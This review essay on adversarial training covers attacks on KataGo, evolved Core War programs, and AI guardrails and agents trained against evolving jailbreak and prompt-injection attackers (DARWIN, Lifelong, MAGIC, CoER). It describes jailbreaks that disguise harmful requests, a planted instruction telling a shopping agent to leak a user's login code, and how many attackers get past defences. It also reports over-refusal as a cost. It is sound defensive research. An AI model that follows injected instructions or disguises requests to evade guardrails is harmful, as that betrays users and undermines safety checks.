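All three are fresh attackers, because they trained against the finished defender. The defender's record against the archive was a poor guide to how well they would do. If each of the nine adversaries in its training data won 3% of games, and adversary 9 won 59%, the average over all ten would be 8.6%.

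The nine rounds gave some protection at high search but no visible protection at low search. The atari and stalling adversaries nearly always lost once the defender had 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of games against the original network at that setting. At 256 visits, the atari adversary won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

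It's also hard to know whether more training would have made the atari adversary effective at high search. Its progress had stalled, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. Adversary 9 never faced more than 512 visits in training and still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, perhaps partly because it descended from a long series of earlier adversaries. An outside attacker would not normally have access to a defender's intermediate versions, so the other two attackers resemble one more closely.

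The training that protected defender 9 also made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games when each used 4,096 visits. Defender 9 was still far stronger than any human.

### KataGo's own adversarial training

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun training it against the ring attack in December 2022. He started a small share of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way, rather than using a live adversary. The share was 0.08% at first, with positions written by hand, and rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples.

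By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained a later version of that adversary against the new network for another 1,098 GPU-days. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It still won by capturing rings, but it nearly always built the same shape inside them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training left fewer ways to attack it.

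Another attack, called the "gift" attack, did not involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but fewer when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained with the repetition rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

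Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the new ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But testing only those two attacks would have missed a remaining weakness. Another adversary, given just 293 GPU-days of further training, beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It also used a ring, but a larger, oblong one.

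This is probably the study's clearest comparison of archived and fresh attacks, because both faced the same network at the same number of visits. KataGo had not necessarily become easier to beat, since the oblong attack also did better than its predecessor against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games. The researchers guess that the earlier adversary happened to settle on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve.

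### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional neural network, which analyses the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. His explanation was plausible because other strong Go programs with convolutional networks had the same weakness.

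To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. With 32,768 visits, it played about as well as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, although a player this weak should not win any. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. This training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. The same adversary also beat a convolutional network trained as a control, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

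The transformer also misjudged rings on an 11-by-11 board, where distance should matter less. A much deeper transformer might do better, but the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness.

### What an attack costs compared with a defence

Tseng and colleagues report that training the atari adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train defender 9. That share is so small partly because most of the defender's computing had nothing to do with defence. Of its 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went into the original KataGo network. The nine rounds of defence took 282, and training the adversaries it learned from, including the original one, took about 6,300. The atari adversary took about 21% as much computing as the defence rounds and those earlier adversaries combined.

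Defending against a particular attack takes less computing than finding it. Adversary 4 needed 1,195 GPU-days to learn its attack, and defender 5 needed 12 to learn how to beat it. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. But each fix protects against too few attacks. The stalling adversary needed only 211 GPU-days to find another way to win, less than the defenders had used over nine rounds, because it could start from the original adversary.

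These figures are also only upper limits on the resources a successful attack needs, since someone else may find an attack that needs fewer.

### Too few attacks, or the wrong lesson

The gift attack could succeed because KataGo had trained on too few kinds of attack. Its archive at the time contained only ring attacks, so the gift attack was a new kind.

That explanation is less convincing for defender 9. It had trained on nine ring-building adversaries, and the three that beat it also built rings. These three were new adversaries from a known family, the second degree of novelty described earlier. The nine may have been too similar, though, since each developed from the one before. Their rings differed in size, position and the stones inside, but the researchers describe this evolution as constrained. They think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program,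 but finding that many was too resource-intensive for them to attempt.

People need far fewer examples than KataGo. An amateur who understands one ring attack can stop nearly all of them by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before the ring is lost. The variations that repeatedly defeated KataGo make little difference to a human player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) concluded in a revised version of their paper that strong Go programs fail to represent the ring as a general feature, even after training on many examples in which it decides the game.

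Unlike the spam filter that had no weight for "fr3e", KataGo receives all the information it needs. It could in principle learn the general rule, but learning each variation separately is apparently enough to do well in training. The evidence for this comes from how the programs play, which is consistent with a flaw in what they represent but doesn't identify that flaw inside the network.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only an equally strong copy of itself may seldom meet the positions that would expose a bad rule for judging groups. Even in the nine-round experiment, 82% of the defender's games were self-play. They suggest trying PSRO or another method that maintains several strategies, but they didn't test one on Go.

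### Later work

According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) changed the network's design by combining convolutional layers with a transformer. The resulting program handled a set of stored ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, but it was still vulnerable. The test did not include a new attacker.

Finding attacks faster would address the main bottleneck in the nine-round procedure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which a program plays badly. It doesn't train an adversary, so it is faster than the method used against KataGo. A collection of such situations could supply more varied training, much as Wu's hand-written positions did. But finding weaknesses faster doesn't establish whether a defender would learn a general lesson from them.

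*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) examines how many attackers a fair test needs, using experiments in reinforcement learning outside Go. The researchers trained six defences and attacked them with 432 adversaries, each trained with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another, so they argue that testers must tune their attacks to each defence separately. Their main tests used more than 2,000 attackers per defence, whereas earlier studies had used as few as 30.

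Defender 9 faced only three attackers of this kind, and at 4,096 visits they won 4%, 5% and 59% of games. If the researchers had stopped after the first two, the nine rounds of training would have looked successful at that search level.

The 2026 study also reports the average result for only the most damaging attackers, with the tester choosing what percentage of all attackers to include. With 432 attackers and a cutoff of 5%, for example, it would cover the 22 or so most damaging. This measure falls between the average over all attackers and the result of the single most damaging one, and weak attackers dilute it much less than they would a plain average.

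## Core War programs evolved against all their predecessors

Tseng and colleagues ran their nine rounds of attack and defence only once, so nobody knows whether a second series would have ended the same way. Core War, a programming game from 1984, needs far less computing than Go. Researchers from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI used it to run 96 separate series, in which each new program fought earlier winners from its own series. They then tested the winners against programs written by people.

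Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, published in January 2026, describes its method as a minimal version of earlier self-play methods, not a new algorithm. SIGEVO's *List of Accepted Papers* includes it among the full papers for a conference on evolutionary computation. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as an image for species that must keep evolving to hold their own against competitors.

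### Fighting in shared memory

Core War programs share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction each. In this experiment the memory had 8,000 addresses, and a battle lasted up to 80,000 steps. A program attacks by writing an invalid instruction over an opponent's code, which crashes the opponent when it reaches that address. The computer treats code and data alike, so programs can also copy themselves or rewrite their own instructions. A program can split into thousands of threads that run side by side, and an opponent has to stop all of them to win.

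Coding Horror's *Core War* names the three broad strategies after rock-paper-scissors. "Paper" programs fill the memory with copies of themselves, "Rock" programs bomb it with invalid instructions, and "Scissors" programs scan for the enemy before attacking. Many programs combine these strategies, each of which has strengths and weaknesses. If each new program adapted only to the previous one, the series could therefore easily cycle through the same strategies.

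### One new program per round

Each series began with a program written by a person. In the first round, the researchers evolved a program to beat it. In the second, they evolved one to do well against both, and so on. A setting called K limited how far back the opponents went. With K = 1, a new program faced only the previous champion, and with K = 10 it faced up to ten earlier ones.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write new programs or improve existing ones. They gave it a description of the game, a manual for the programming language and a few examples. Larger models did not do significantly better in early trials.

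The researchers chose which programs to keep using MAP-Elites, a search method that preserves variety. It sorts programs into a grid by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best program in each cell. A new program competes for a place only with programs that behave similarly, so an unusual one can survive while it is still mediocre. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

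They averaged 1,920 of these grids from the 96 series with K = 10, so each series probably lasted 20 rounds. If so, new programs stopped facing the oldest champions about halfway through, even in what the researchers call the full method.

The score for program i in a battle between N programs lasting T steps was

fitness(i) = the sum over all steps of (N/T) × [1 if i is still alive, otherwise 0] / [number of programs still alive]

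In a battle, N programs share N points, which are released evenly over time and split equally among the programs still alive. If two programs both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one dies a quarter of the way through, it gets 0.25 and the other gets 1.75. A program therefore gains by surviving, and gains more by killing its opponents early.

In later rounds, the new program fought its predecessors all at once. A program therefore also gained when its opponents killed one another, which wouldn't happen if its score were averaged over separate matches. Suppose a newcomer faces ten old champions and four of them crash immediately. If the remaining seven programs, including the newcomer, survive, each gets 11/7, or about 1.6 points, even if the newcomer attacked none of the others. The newcomer could also lose to one champion in a direct match and still score well in the group.

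### Specialists and generalists

Before running the series, the researchers tried a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, searching for 1,000 steps against that one opponent. One program beats another if it has the higher average score over 20 battles from random starting positions.

| Programs tested | Human programs beaten | Beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One program from the model, without evolution (average) | 1.7% | – |
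| Eight programs from the model, together | 22.1% | – |
| All the evolved programs, together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved program (average) | – | 27.9% |

A human program counts toward the 96.3% if any of the evolved programs could beat or tie it, so that figure measures the whole collection. The 27.9% is more relevant to someone entering a tournament with one program. The researchers conclude that the individual programs were brittle and had probably overfitted to the opponents they trained against.

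Developers who trained a separate filter against each of 294 spammers could make the equally impressive claim that nearly every spammer could be stopped by at least one filter. But they wouldn't know which spammer had sent a given email, so they wouldn't know which filter to use. They could block any message that at least one filter flagged, but then they would block every legitimate message that any of the 294 filters flagged by mistake.

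### What a longer history added

The main experiment started from 96 varied human programs. The researchers measured each champion's "generality", the share of 317 human programs that it could beat or tie. Average generality rose over the rounds. The champions had not trained against these 317 programs, so they improved against unfamiliar opponents as well as against their predecessors, at least on this measure.

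It is less clear that the archive caused the increase in generality. Generality rose at every history length, including K = 1, where a new program trained against only one opponent. The researchers don't claim that it rose faster with a longer history, and their significance tests only compared each trend with a flat line. They suggest that a small but changing set of opponents can push programs towards generality. This fits both K = 1 and K = 10, since the set of opponents changed every round in both.

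The clear effect of a longer history was fewer cycles. Raising K from 1 to 10 cut the number of three-champion cycles by 77%.

Training against a longer history comes close to selecting directly for fewer cycles. Suppose champion B evolved to beat champion A, and C then evolved to beat B. With K = 1, nothing in C's training stops it from losing to A and completing a cycle. With a longer history, C also trains against A. A drop in cycles is therefore historical progress, but it isn't evidence of general progress. Similarly, in AlphaStar's simplified tests, agents that forgot less were not always stronger. Draws would also lower the cycle count, because a cycle needs three outright wins.

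Comparing K = 1 with K = 10 also doesn't test an archive against no archive, because at every history length the researchers started each round's search with all the earlier champions as candidates. New programs in the K = 1 series could therefore build on old ones they didn't have to fight. This might have helped generality by preserving useful code. It might also have encouraged cycling, because the search already had any old champion that could beat the latest one, and at K = 1 that champion's losses to others didn't count.

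The researchers could have tested what the stored opponents contributed by adding a version that started each round from the latest champion alone. Another useful control would be a search that spent the same number of steps on one fixed opponent. If that search produced equally general programs, the gain would have come from the extra search rather than from changing opponents.

### Similar behaviour in separate series

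Champions from different series behaved more alike as the rounds went on, as measured by their scores against each of the 317 human-written programs, but their source code did not become more similar. Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

The effect was weak and appeared only in statistics over many series, not in each one. The fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within each series, behaviour changed more slowly over time. The researchers expected some slowing as the list of opponents grew, an effect Miconi had described.

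Even weak convergence matters for tests that use opponents from separate runs. If those runs drift towards the same behaviour, their champions may share weaknesses that a match between them is unlikely to expose. Similarly, two spam-filter teams that start from scratch but use the same language model to write their attacks might end up with archives that are less independent than they look.

### Opponents that stood still

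The 317 human programs are more like a held-out attack family than new attackers. They came from public collections, so GPT-4.1 mini may have been trained on some of them. But its first attempts beat only 1.7% of human programs, so it can't have learned to reliably reproduce the strong ones.

One of the best champions, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 254 of the 317, tied with 14 and lost to 49. The researchers chose it as a strong example, so it isn't typical. Despite its high average, an opponent who knew its record could beat it by entering one of those 49.

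The researchers could have run a harder test with the tools they already had, by freezing a finished champion and running their 1,000-step search against it, as they had done with each of the 294 human programs. Together, the programs from those searches beat 89.1% of the human ones, so the search was good at finding programs that beat a fixed opponent. Running it against champions from rounds 1, 10 and 20 would have shown whether later champions were harder to exploit. In the K = 1 series, each round was in effect such an attack on the previous champion, so a fall in the winning scores over the rounds would also suggest that later champions were harder to exploit.

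Core War players have their own archive, Koenigstuhl, and they use it in more ways than the experiment did. Core War UK says it holds more than 4,000 published programs, over twelve times as many as the researchers tested against. According to the *CoreWar "Koenigstuhl" Page*, every program in a category fights every other, and no program ever drops out. Core War UK's *What is Core War?* reports that in 2023 the archive gained a graph linking each of the top 50 programs to the opponent that beats it by the most.

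A 2025 contest for very small programs scored entries against a Nash equilibrium, then calculated a new equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) weights its opponents in the same way. Under this scoring, an entry gets little reward for beating programs that good players would never choose.

Human players also adapt, whereas the 317 programs in the experiment could not change in response to the champions. A program called Monster_Human_Grunt joined one of the game's running tournaments in January 2006 and survived 2,289 challenges before newer programs pushed it out in 2023.

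### From Core War to filters

Sakana AI suggests that similar methods could help automate red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before release. Core War is a safe place to practise because its programs can run only on the simulated machine. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, a later page by Sakana AI, describes the experiment as a foundation for self-improving AI in cybersecurity. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 440*, Clark (2026) expects millions of AI agents to compete in cybersecurity and the economy much as programs do in Core War.

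The red-teaming suggestion is reasonable, since the single-round searches did find programs that beat most of their fixed targets. Using the method to train a filter is harder. In Core War, the simulator determines exactly which program died and when. When a program rewrites spam, getting past the filter doesn't show that the attack worked, because the message may no longer be spam. When GPT-3 reworded attacks on Redwood's injury classifier, most of the rewordings that people checked no longer contained an injury.

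Even in Core War, exact scoring can take a lot of computation and have loopholes. Measuring one champion's generality takes 6,340 battles, and the researchers tried to predict the result from the source code instead. Their best predictor explained 46% of the variation. They also had to modify the simulator because the language model's programs exploited oddities in it, for example by producing extremely large numbers.

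Where no exact score exists, developers can train a judge and keep improving it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved AI agents together with the models that evaluated them, on tasks such as writing mathematical proofs and scientific papers. For proofs, they anchored the evaluator to human grades. For papers, they selected reviewers that were equally strict with human and AI work, to counter a bias towards AI writing. The resulting writers' papers were accepted about 1.8 times as often as the baseline's, but the panel accepting them also consisted of AI agents. A filter developer could similarly evolve a judge of whether a rewritten message is still spam, but would need people to check that the attacker hadn't just learned to fool the judge.

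Core War is also symmetric. Each champion both attacks and defends, so the researchers could add it directly to the opposition. A spam filter can't send spam, so its developers have to evolve attackers separately, as in the predator and prey experiments. If those attackers stop improving, the filter has nothing new to learn from.

Finally, a Core War program can overwrite any address, and doing so can damage only its opponents or itself. A spam filter also processes legitimate mail, which it can wrongly block, and the Core War fitness formula has no term for that kind of error.

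## Jailbreak filters trained with an evolving attacker

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to help with something it should refuse, usually by disguising the request. Many developers protect their models with a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. Like a spam filter, a guardrail can let attacks through or block harmless requests.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, which means retraining quickly on the first few examples of each new jailbreak. This works only after someone has noticed the attack. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a guardrail against a program that keeps developing new attacks.

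### A growing pool of strategies

DARWIN's attacker is a language model with a pool of written strategies for disguising requests. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200, with new ones taken from public sources or made by altering and combining old ones. A strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the others and usually works against a small language model. The attacker uses the guardrail's verdicts to choose what to try next, and if one disguise fails, it can add another on top.

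The two sides take turns to change:

attacker(t + 1) = attacker(t) with new strategies and updated preferences among them

guardrail(t + 1) = guardrail(t) retrained on the attacks that attacker(t + 1) aims at guardrail(t)

The researchers started from an existing guardrail, Qwen3Guard, and ran 20 rounds. The attacker had up to 20 tries to disguise each prompt so that the guardrail would misclassify it. The guardrail then trained on the first disguise that worked, or on the last one if none did. A separate language model discarded any disguised prompt whose request differed from the original.

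DARWIN's archive contains strategies rather than old messages. Each round uses newly written prompts, but the old strategies stay in the pool, so they can keep reappearing in new wording.

### Disguising harmless prompts

DARWIN also disguises harmless prompts, because otherwise the guardrail could learn to flag every disguised prompt. The phishing detector MultiPhishGuard trained on altered legitimate emails for the same reason. Each round has 500 training examples, made up of 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts in both original and disguised form.

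The guardrail's training minimises

L = [average loss on the disguised prompts] + λ × [average loss on the original prompts]

The loss on a prompt is −log p, where p is the probability the guardrail assigns to the correct label. The second term keeps the guardrail from getting worse at classifying ordinary prompts, and the researchers set λ to 1.

Suppose a guardrail rates every disguised prompt 90% likely to be unsafe. Its loss is about 0.11 on each harmful prompt and 2.30 on each harmless one. With nine harmless prompts for every harmful one, the average loss is 2.08. A guardrail that rates them all 10% likely to be unsafe has a much lower average loss, 0.33, but it misses every disguised attack. To get the loss close to zero, the guardrail has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

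Qi and colleagues measured the effect of the harmless prompts by removing them in two steps. The table gives the percentage of harmless test prompts that each guardrail let through. The first set contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and the second tests whether a guardrail blocks too much.

| Harmless prompts in training | Everyday questions | Over-blocking test |
|---|---|---|
| Original and disguised | 98.8 | 80.0 |
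| Original only | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| None | 58.2 | 25.0 |

The guardrails in the last two rows caught more harmful prompts than the full version. Developers who looked only at the evasion rate would therefore have preferred a guardrail that blocked about 40% of everyday questions.

### Did the attacker need to change?

Qi and colleagues compared several ways of producing the training attacks, with the same number of examples and the same budget for each. The table gives recall, the percentage of harmful prompts that the guardrail caught, averaged over nine public test sets.

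| Source of the training attacks | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3Guard) | 84.7 |
| Fixed dataset written by the final attacker | 89.6 |
| Frozen attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3 |
| Frozen attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5 |
| Growing attacker without feedback from the guardrail | 91.7 |
| Growing attacker with feedback (DARWIN) | 95.0 |

The fixed dataset and the frozen attacker drew on the same 200 strategies, but the frozen attacker could aim new prompts at the current guardrail, which raised recall by 2.9 points. When the pool of strategies grew during training without feedback, recall was slightly lower than with all 200 strategies from the start. With feedback, it was 3.3 points higher.

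These differences are small enough to need some caution. The published settings list a single random seed, so another training run might have changed the order of the middle rows. The comparison also reports only recall, which a guardrail can raise by flagging more inputs, harmful or not. The 10.3-point gain over the original guardrail is uneven, since 4.2 of those points come from one of the nine test sets, where recall rose from 52% to 90%.

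### One prompt or sixty tries

All nine test sets are fixed lists of prompts, and a guardrail can score well on such a list yet fail when an attacker disguises requests from it. The original Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, one of the nine. But when DARWIN's final attacker disguised HarmBench requests, with up to 60 tries at each, it got 99.7% of them past the same guardrail, needing fewer than three tries on average.

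Part of that contrast arises because a request counts as a success if any try gets through. If a guardrail blocks 95% of disguised prompts and each try is independent, the chance that all 60 tries fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker succeeds with about 95% of requests. Real tries aren't independent, and DARWIN's attacker improves its choices as it goes. Still, a low evasion rate per prompt gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying.

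Qi and colleagues also saved the attacker and the guardrail at seven pool sizes, from 50 to 200 strategies, and ran every attacker against every guardrail. The guardrails stayed fixed, while the attackers had up to 60 tries per request and could respond to the verdicts. Later attackers did better against earlier guardrails. The attacker saved at 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guardrail saved at 50. Later guardrails also resisted earlier attackers better. Both sides therefore made historical progress, as KataGo's defenders and adversaries had.

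The diagonal of this table, where each guardrail is tested against the attacker from its own stage, would show whether the guardrail was catching up. The paper's discussion gives no rate for the diagonal, but concludes that newly evolved attacks still exposed weaknesses. Even a low rate would be hard to interpret, because a guardrail's latest training attacks come from roughly the same attacker. The entries just to the right of the diagonal, where each guardrail is tested against the next attacker, better indicate how it would have performed in use.

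### Attack families kept out of training

To test the guardrail on attacks outside the archive, the researchers held out several attack families from both the attacker's development and the guardrail's training. They separated families by how the attacks work, not by their wording, and removed near-duplicates with a similarity filter and by hand, so that the families would differ in more than name. They then used 30 strategies from the held-out families to disguise 100 harmful requests that were also absent from training.

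Expanding DARWIN's pool from 50 strategies to 200 roughly halved the evasion rate for attacks from unfamiliar families, from 54% to 26%. Training for longer against a fixed pool of 50 hardly helped, leaving the rate at 49%. The rate was 38% for a guardrail trained without feedback to the attacker.

This is fairly good evidence that a varied archive can help against attacks from outside it. It is less clear that the archive has to grow during training, because the researchers didn't run this test on a guardrail trained with all 200 strategies from the start. They also note that "unseen" means only that the attacks were absent from their own training. Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on similar attacks earlier.

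The remaining 26% is about five times the share of harmful prompts that the finished guardrail missed on the public test sets. The researchers wrote the held-out attacks once and used the same ones for every version, so 26% is the rate for single prompts that nobody adapted to the guardrail. An attacker who could choose among these attacks after seeing the verdicts would probably do better. With five independent tries at 26% each, the chance of at least one success is 78%.

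The grid of attackers and guardrails includes attacks that adapt to a fixed guardrail, but those attackers all come from the series used to train it. Qi and colleagues ran six other attack methods against two existing guardrails. They report no such test of their own DARWIN guardrail, so it hasn't yet been tested against an adaptive attacker from outside that series.

### Two earlier defenders under a new attack

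Two earlier projects also trained an attacker and a defender together, but their defender was the language model itself. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started their attacker with strategies that another model had extracted from ten research papers. They stored successful and failed attacks separately. The attacker trained on its successes and analysed its failures to decide what to try next.

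The researchers then trained the defender on the successful attacks, paired with refusals, and on ordinary helpful conversations. Each time, they restarted from the original defender instead of the latest one to reduce forgetting. The retraining loop for spam filters was similar.

Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of training. The first-round attacker succeeded on 73% of requests against the original defender. The most common kind of attack made up about a quarter of the successes in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when other kinds replaced it. By the end, training had reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%.

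That 7% is weak evidence of how the defender would do against a fresh attacker. Each round ends by updating the defender, so the last attacker had trained against the previous version of it. Wang and colleagues call this attacker's new attacks "unseen", and the attacks did use requests that were not in training. But the defender had trained on successful attacks from the same series of attackers, so the new attacks reach the second degree of novelty at most.

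A year later, Qi and colleagues attacked the released second-round defender with DARWIN's final attacker, which succeeded on 92% of requests after about 21 tries on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 7% from Wang and colleagues, who allowed eight tries per request instead of 60 and used different requests and a different judge of success. Even so, anyone relying on the 7% would have badly misjudged how the defender would do against an attacker it hadn't been trained against.

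The other project is MAGIC (Wen and colleagues, 2026). Its attacker is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, taking turns with the defender. DARWIN's attacker succeeded with every request against two of the three released MAGIC defenders and with 97% of requests against the third.

Qi and colleagues suggest that attackers like these are weaker partly because their skills exist only in the model's weights, where further training can overwrite old strategies. An explicit pool keeps them. This is plausible, but the experiments compare whole systems and don't measure how much either attacker forgot.

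### Hidden instructions for agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email or make purchases. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for a shopping agent to send its user's login code to someone else. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Zhan and colleagues found in a 2025 study that adaptive attacks broke published defences against it.

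In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to ignore such instructions and still finish its task. An attacker model wrote the hidden text. It could see what the agent had done so far, and if the first injection failed, it could write a different one for the next place the agent looked. Automatic checks recorded whether the attack worked and whether the agent completed the task.

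The agent's reward was

- 1 for completing the task without falling for the attack,
- −0.2 for avoiding the attack but not completing the task,
- −1 for falling for the attack, whether or not it completed the task.

The middle value, −0.2 for giving up, determines when giving up is worthwhile. Suppose an agent that attempts the task falls for the attack with probability p, for a reward of −1, and otherwise completes the task safely, for a reward of 1. Its average reward is 1 − 2p, which is higher than −0.2 when p is below 60%, so the agent has an incentive to keep working unless the attack is at least that likely to succeed. The simulated drones that learned to hide from their target had no such incentive to keep working.

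### Old opponents on both sides

Zhang and colleagues kept frozen copies of earlier attackers and defenders. When an exercise included an attack, they paired the current attacker with the current defender 40% of the time, an earlier attacker with the current defender 25% of the time, and the current attacker with an earlier defender 25% of the time. The remaining 10% used standard attacks from a fixed list. They used four frozen copies from each side at any time, favouring those that had earned higher rewards.

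The table compares training with and without these old opponents. Safe completion means the agent finished the task without falling for the attack. The last column gives the attacker's success rate against the original, untrained agent. All figures are percentages.

| Old opponents | Safe completion | Attack success on trained agent | Attacker's success on original agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
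| Old attackers only | 52.2 | 28.0 | 58.2 |
| Old defenders only | 52.7 | 27.5 | 63.1 |
| Both | 54.1 | 26.4 | 65.7 |

The archive made little difference to the agent. When both the agent and the attacker trained against old opponents, the agent safely completed 28 more of the 1,187 test cases than when neither did. Some of this gain may be chance, because the researchers trained each version only once and repeated tests of the same agent varied by about a percentage point. The attacker benefited more, mainly from facing old defenders. A stronger attacker could still help a defence indirectly, if developers use it to produce better training data.

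### Learning from demonstrations

In the last stage of CoER, two stronger language models carried out training tasks while stored attackers tried to mislead them. The researchers kept 4,907 runs in which the model completed the task safely, added 853 successful runs without an attack, and trained the agent to imitate them.

This made a far larger difference than the old opponents had. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the original agent, the agent after training against the attacker, and the finished agent.

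| Test | Original | After training against the attacker | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacker from the same training run | 41.3 | 25.8 | 0.2 |
| InjecAgent, a fixed set of attacks | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent with stronger wording | 22.7 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| AgentLAB, attacks by GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 15.8 | 14.1 |

The first row is closest to an archive test. Its tasks are new, but its attacker comes from the same series as those used to collect the demonstrations. The demonstrations also worked well against the InjecAgent attacks, which were not used in training.

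The demonstrations helped much less on AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the attacks and the attackers' goals were of types not seen in training, though some of the agent's tasks and tools were familiar. They cut attack success from 25.8% to 0.2% against the familiar attacker, but only from 15.8% to 14.1% against GPT-5.4, which could rewrite a failed attack at most once.

By contrast, the earlier stage of training carried over well, reducing attack success by 15.5 points against the familiar attacker and by 21.6 points against GPT-5.4. A developer who tested only against attackers from the training run would have credited the demonstrations with most of the improvement, although they added little on the AgentLAB test. They did raise safe completion there from 70.4% to 77.1%, mostly because the agent finished more tasks.

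A controlled comparison suggests that using stored attackers to collect the demonstrations made them more useful against attackers of the same kind. When the researchers used a fixed set of attacks instead, with the same teachers and amount of data, the familiar attacker succeeded in 9.0% of cases rather than 0.25%. They didn't repeat this comparison with GPT-5.4.

### A fresh attacker with little to learn from

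Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished agent and trained an attacker against it, starting from a copy saved partway through the earlier training. In runs where the attacker's text reached the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0.36% to a peak of 0.59%, then fell.

This counts as a fresh attacker, and the result is encouraging. But the reward for a failed attack hardly varied, so an attacker that almost always failed had little guidance on how to improve. The researchers who attacked KataGo avoided this problem by starting with a weakened defender. The GPT-5.4 test suggests that successful attacks on the agent were not especially rare, at least for other goals, so this attacker may have been unable to find them. The attacker also shared its base model with the agent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might expose weaknesses this one misses.

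Repeated attempts also raised the success rate of the old attackers. A single attempt succeeded in 0.25% of cases, but when four stored attackers made two attempts each, at least one of the eight succeeded in 5.0% of cases. This rate was 15.0% when the agent had learned from demonstrations collected under fixed attacks.

### What robustness costs in usefulness

In one test without attacks, CoER's agent completed 127 of 157 tasks both before and after training. But its score fell from 15 to 11 on the 16 banking tasks and from 17 to 15 on the 20 travel tasks. It made up for these losses mainly in shopping, where its score rose from 7 to 12 out of 20. The numbers are small, but the drop in banking would matter more to a bank than the unchanged average.

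Zhang and colleagues also ran the Lifelong and MAGIC defenders on the same tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time against one Lifelong defender, but it completed just 7.6% of tasks without an attack. For a MAGIC defender, the figures were 18.6% and 25.5%. Both were trained for conversation and started from different models, so their safety training may not be why they completed so few tasks. Even so, the Lifelong defender's low attack success rate would be misleading by itself, since a model that did nothing would also resist every attack.

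A guardrail is less useful if it blocks harmless prompts, which researchers call over-refusal. DARWIN's guardrail passed nearly all the prompts in six ordinary question sets. On two sets designed to reveal over-refusal, it passed 97.6% and 80.0%, compared with 94.0% and 59.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, the next best guardrail by average recall. DARWIN's training therefore improved on existing guardrails both at catching harmful prompts and at passing harmless ones, though its guardrail still blocked a fifth of the harmless prompts in the harder set.

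Even a low rate of over-refusal matters when attacks are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that a guardrail catches 95% of harmful prompts and passes 98.8% of harmless ones, the latter being the rate at which DARWIN's guardrail passed everyday questions. Out of a million prompts, it would block 950 harmful ones and about 12,000 harmless ones.
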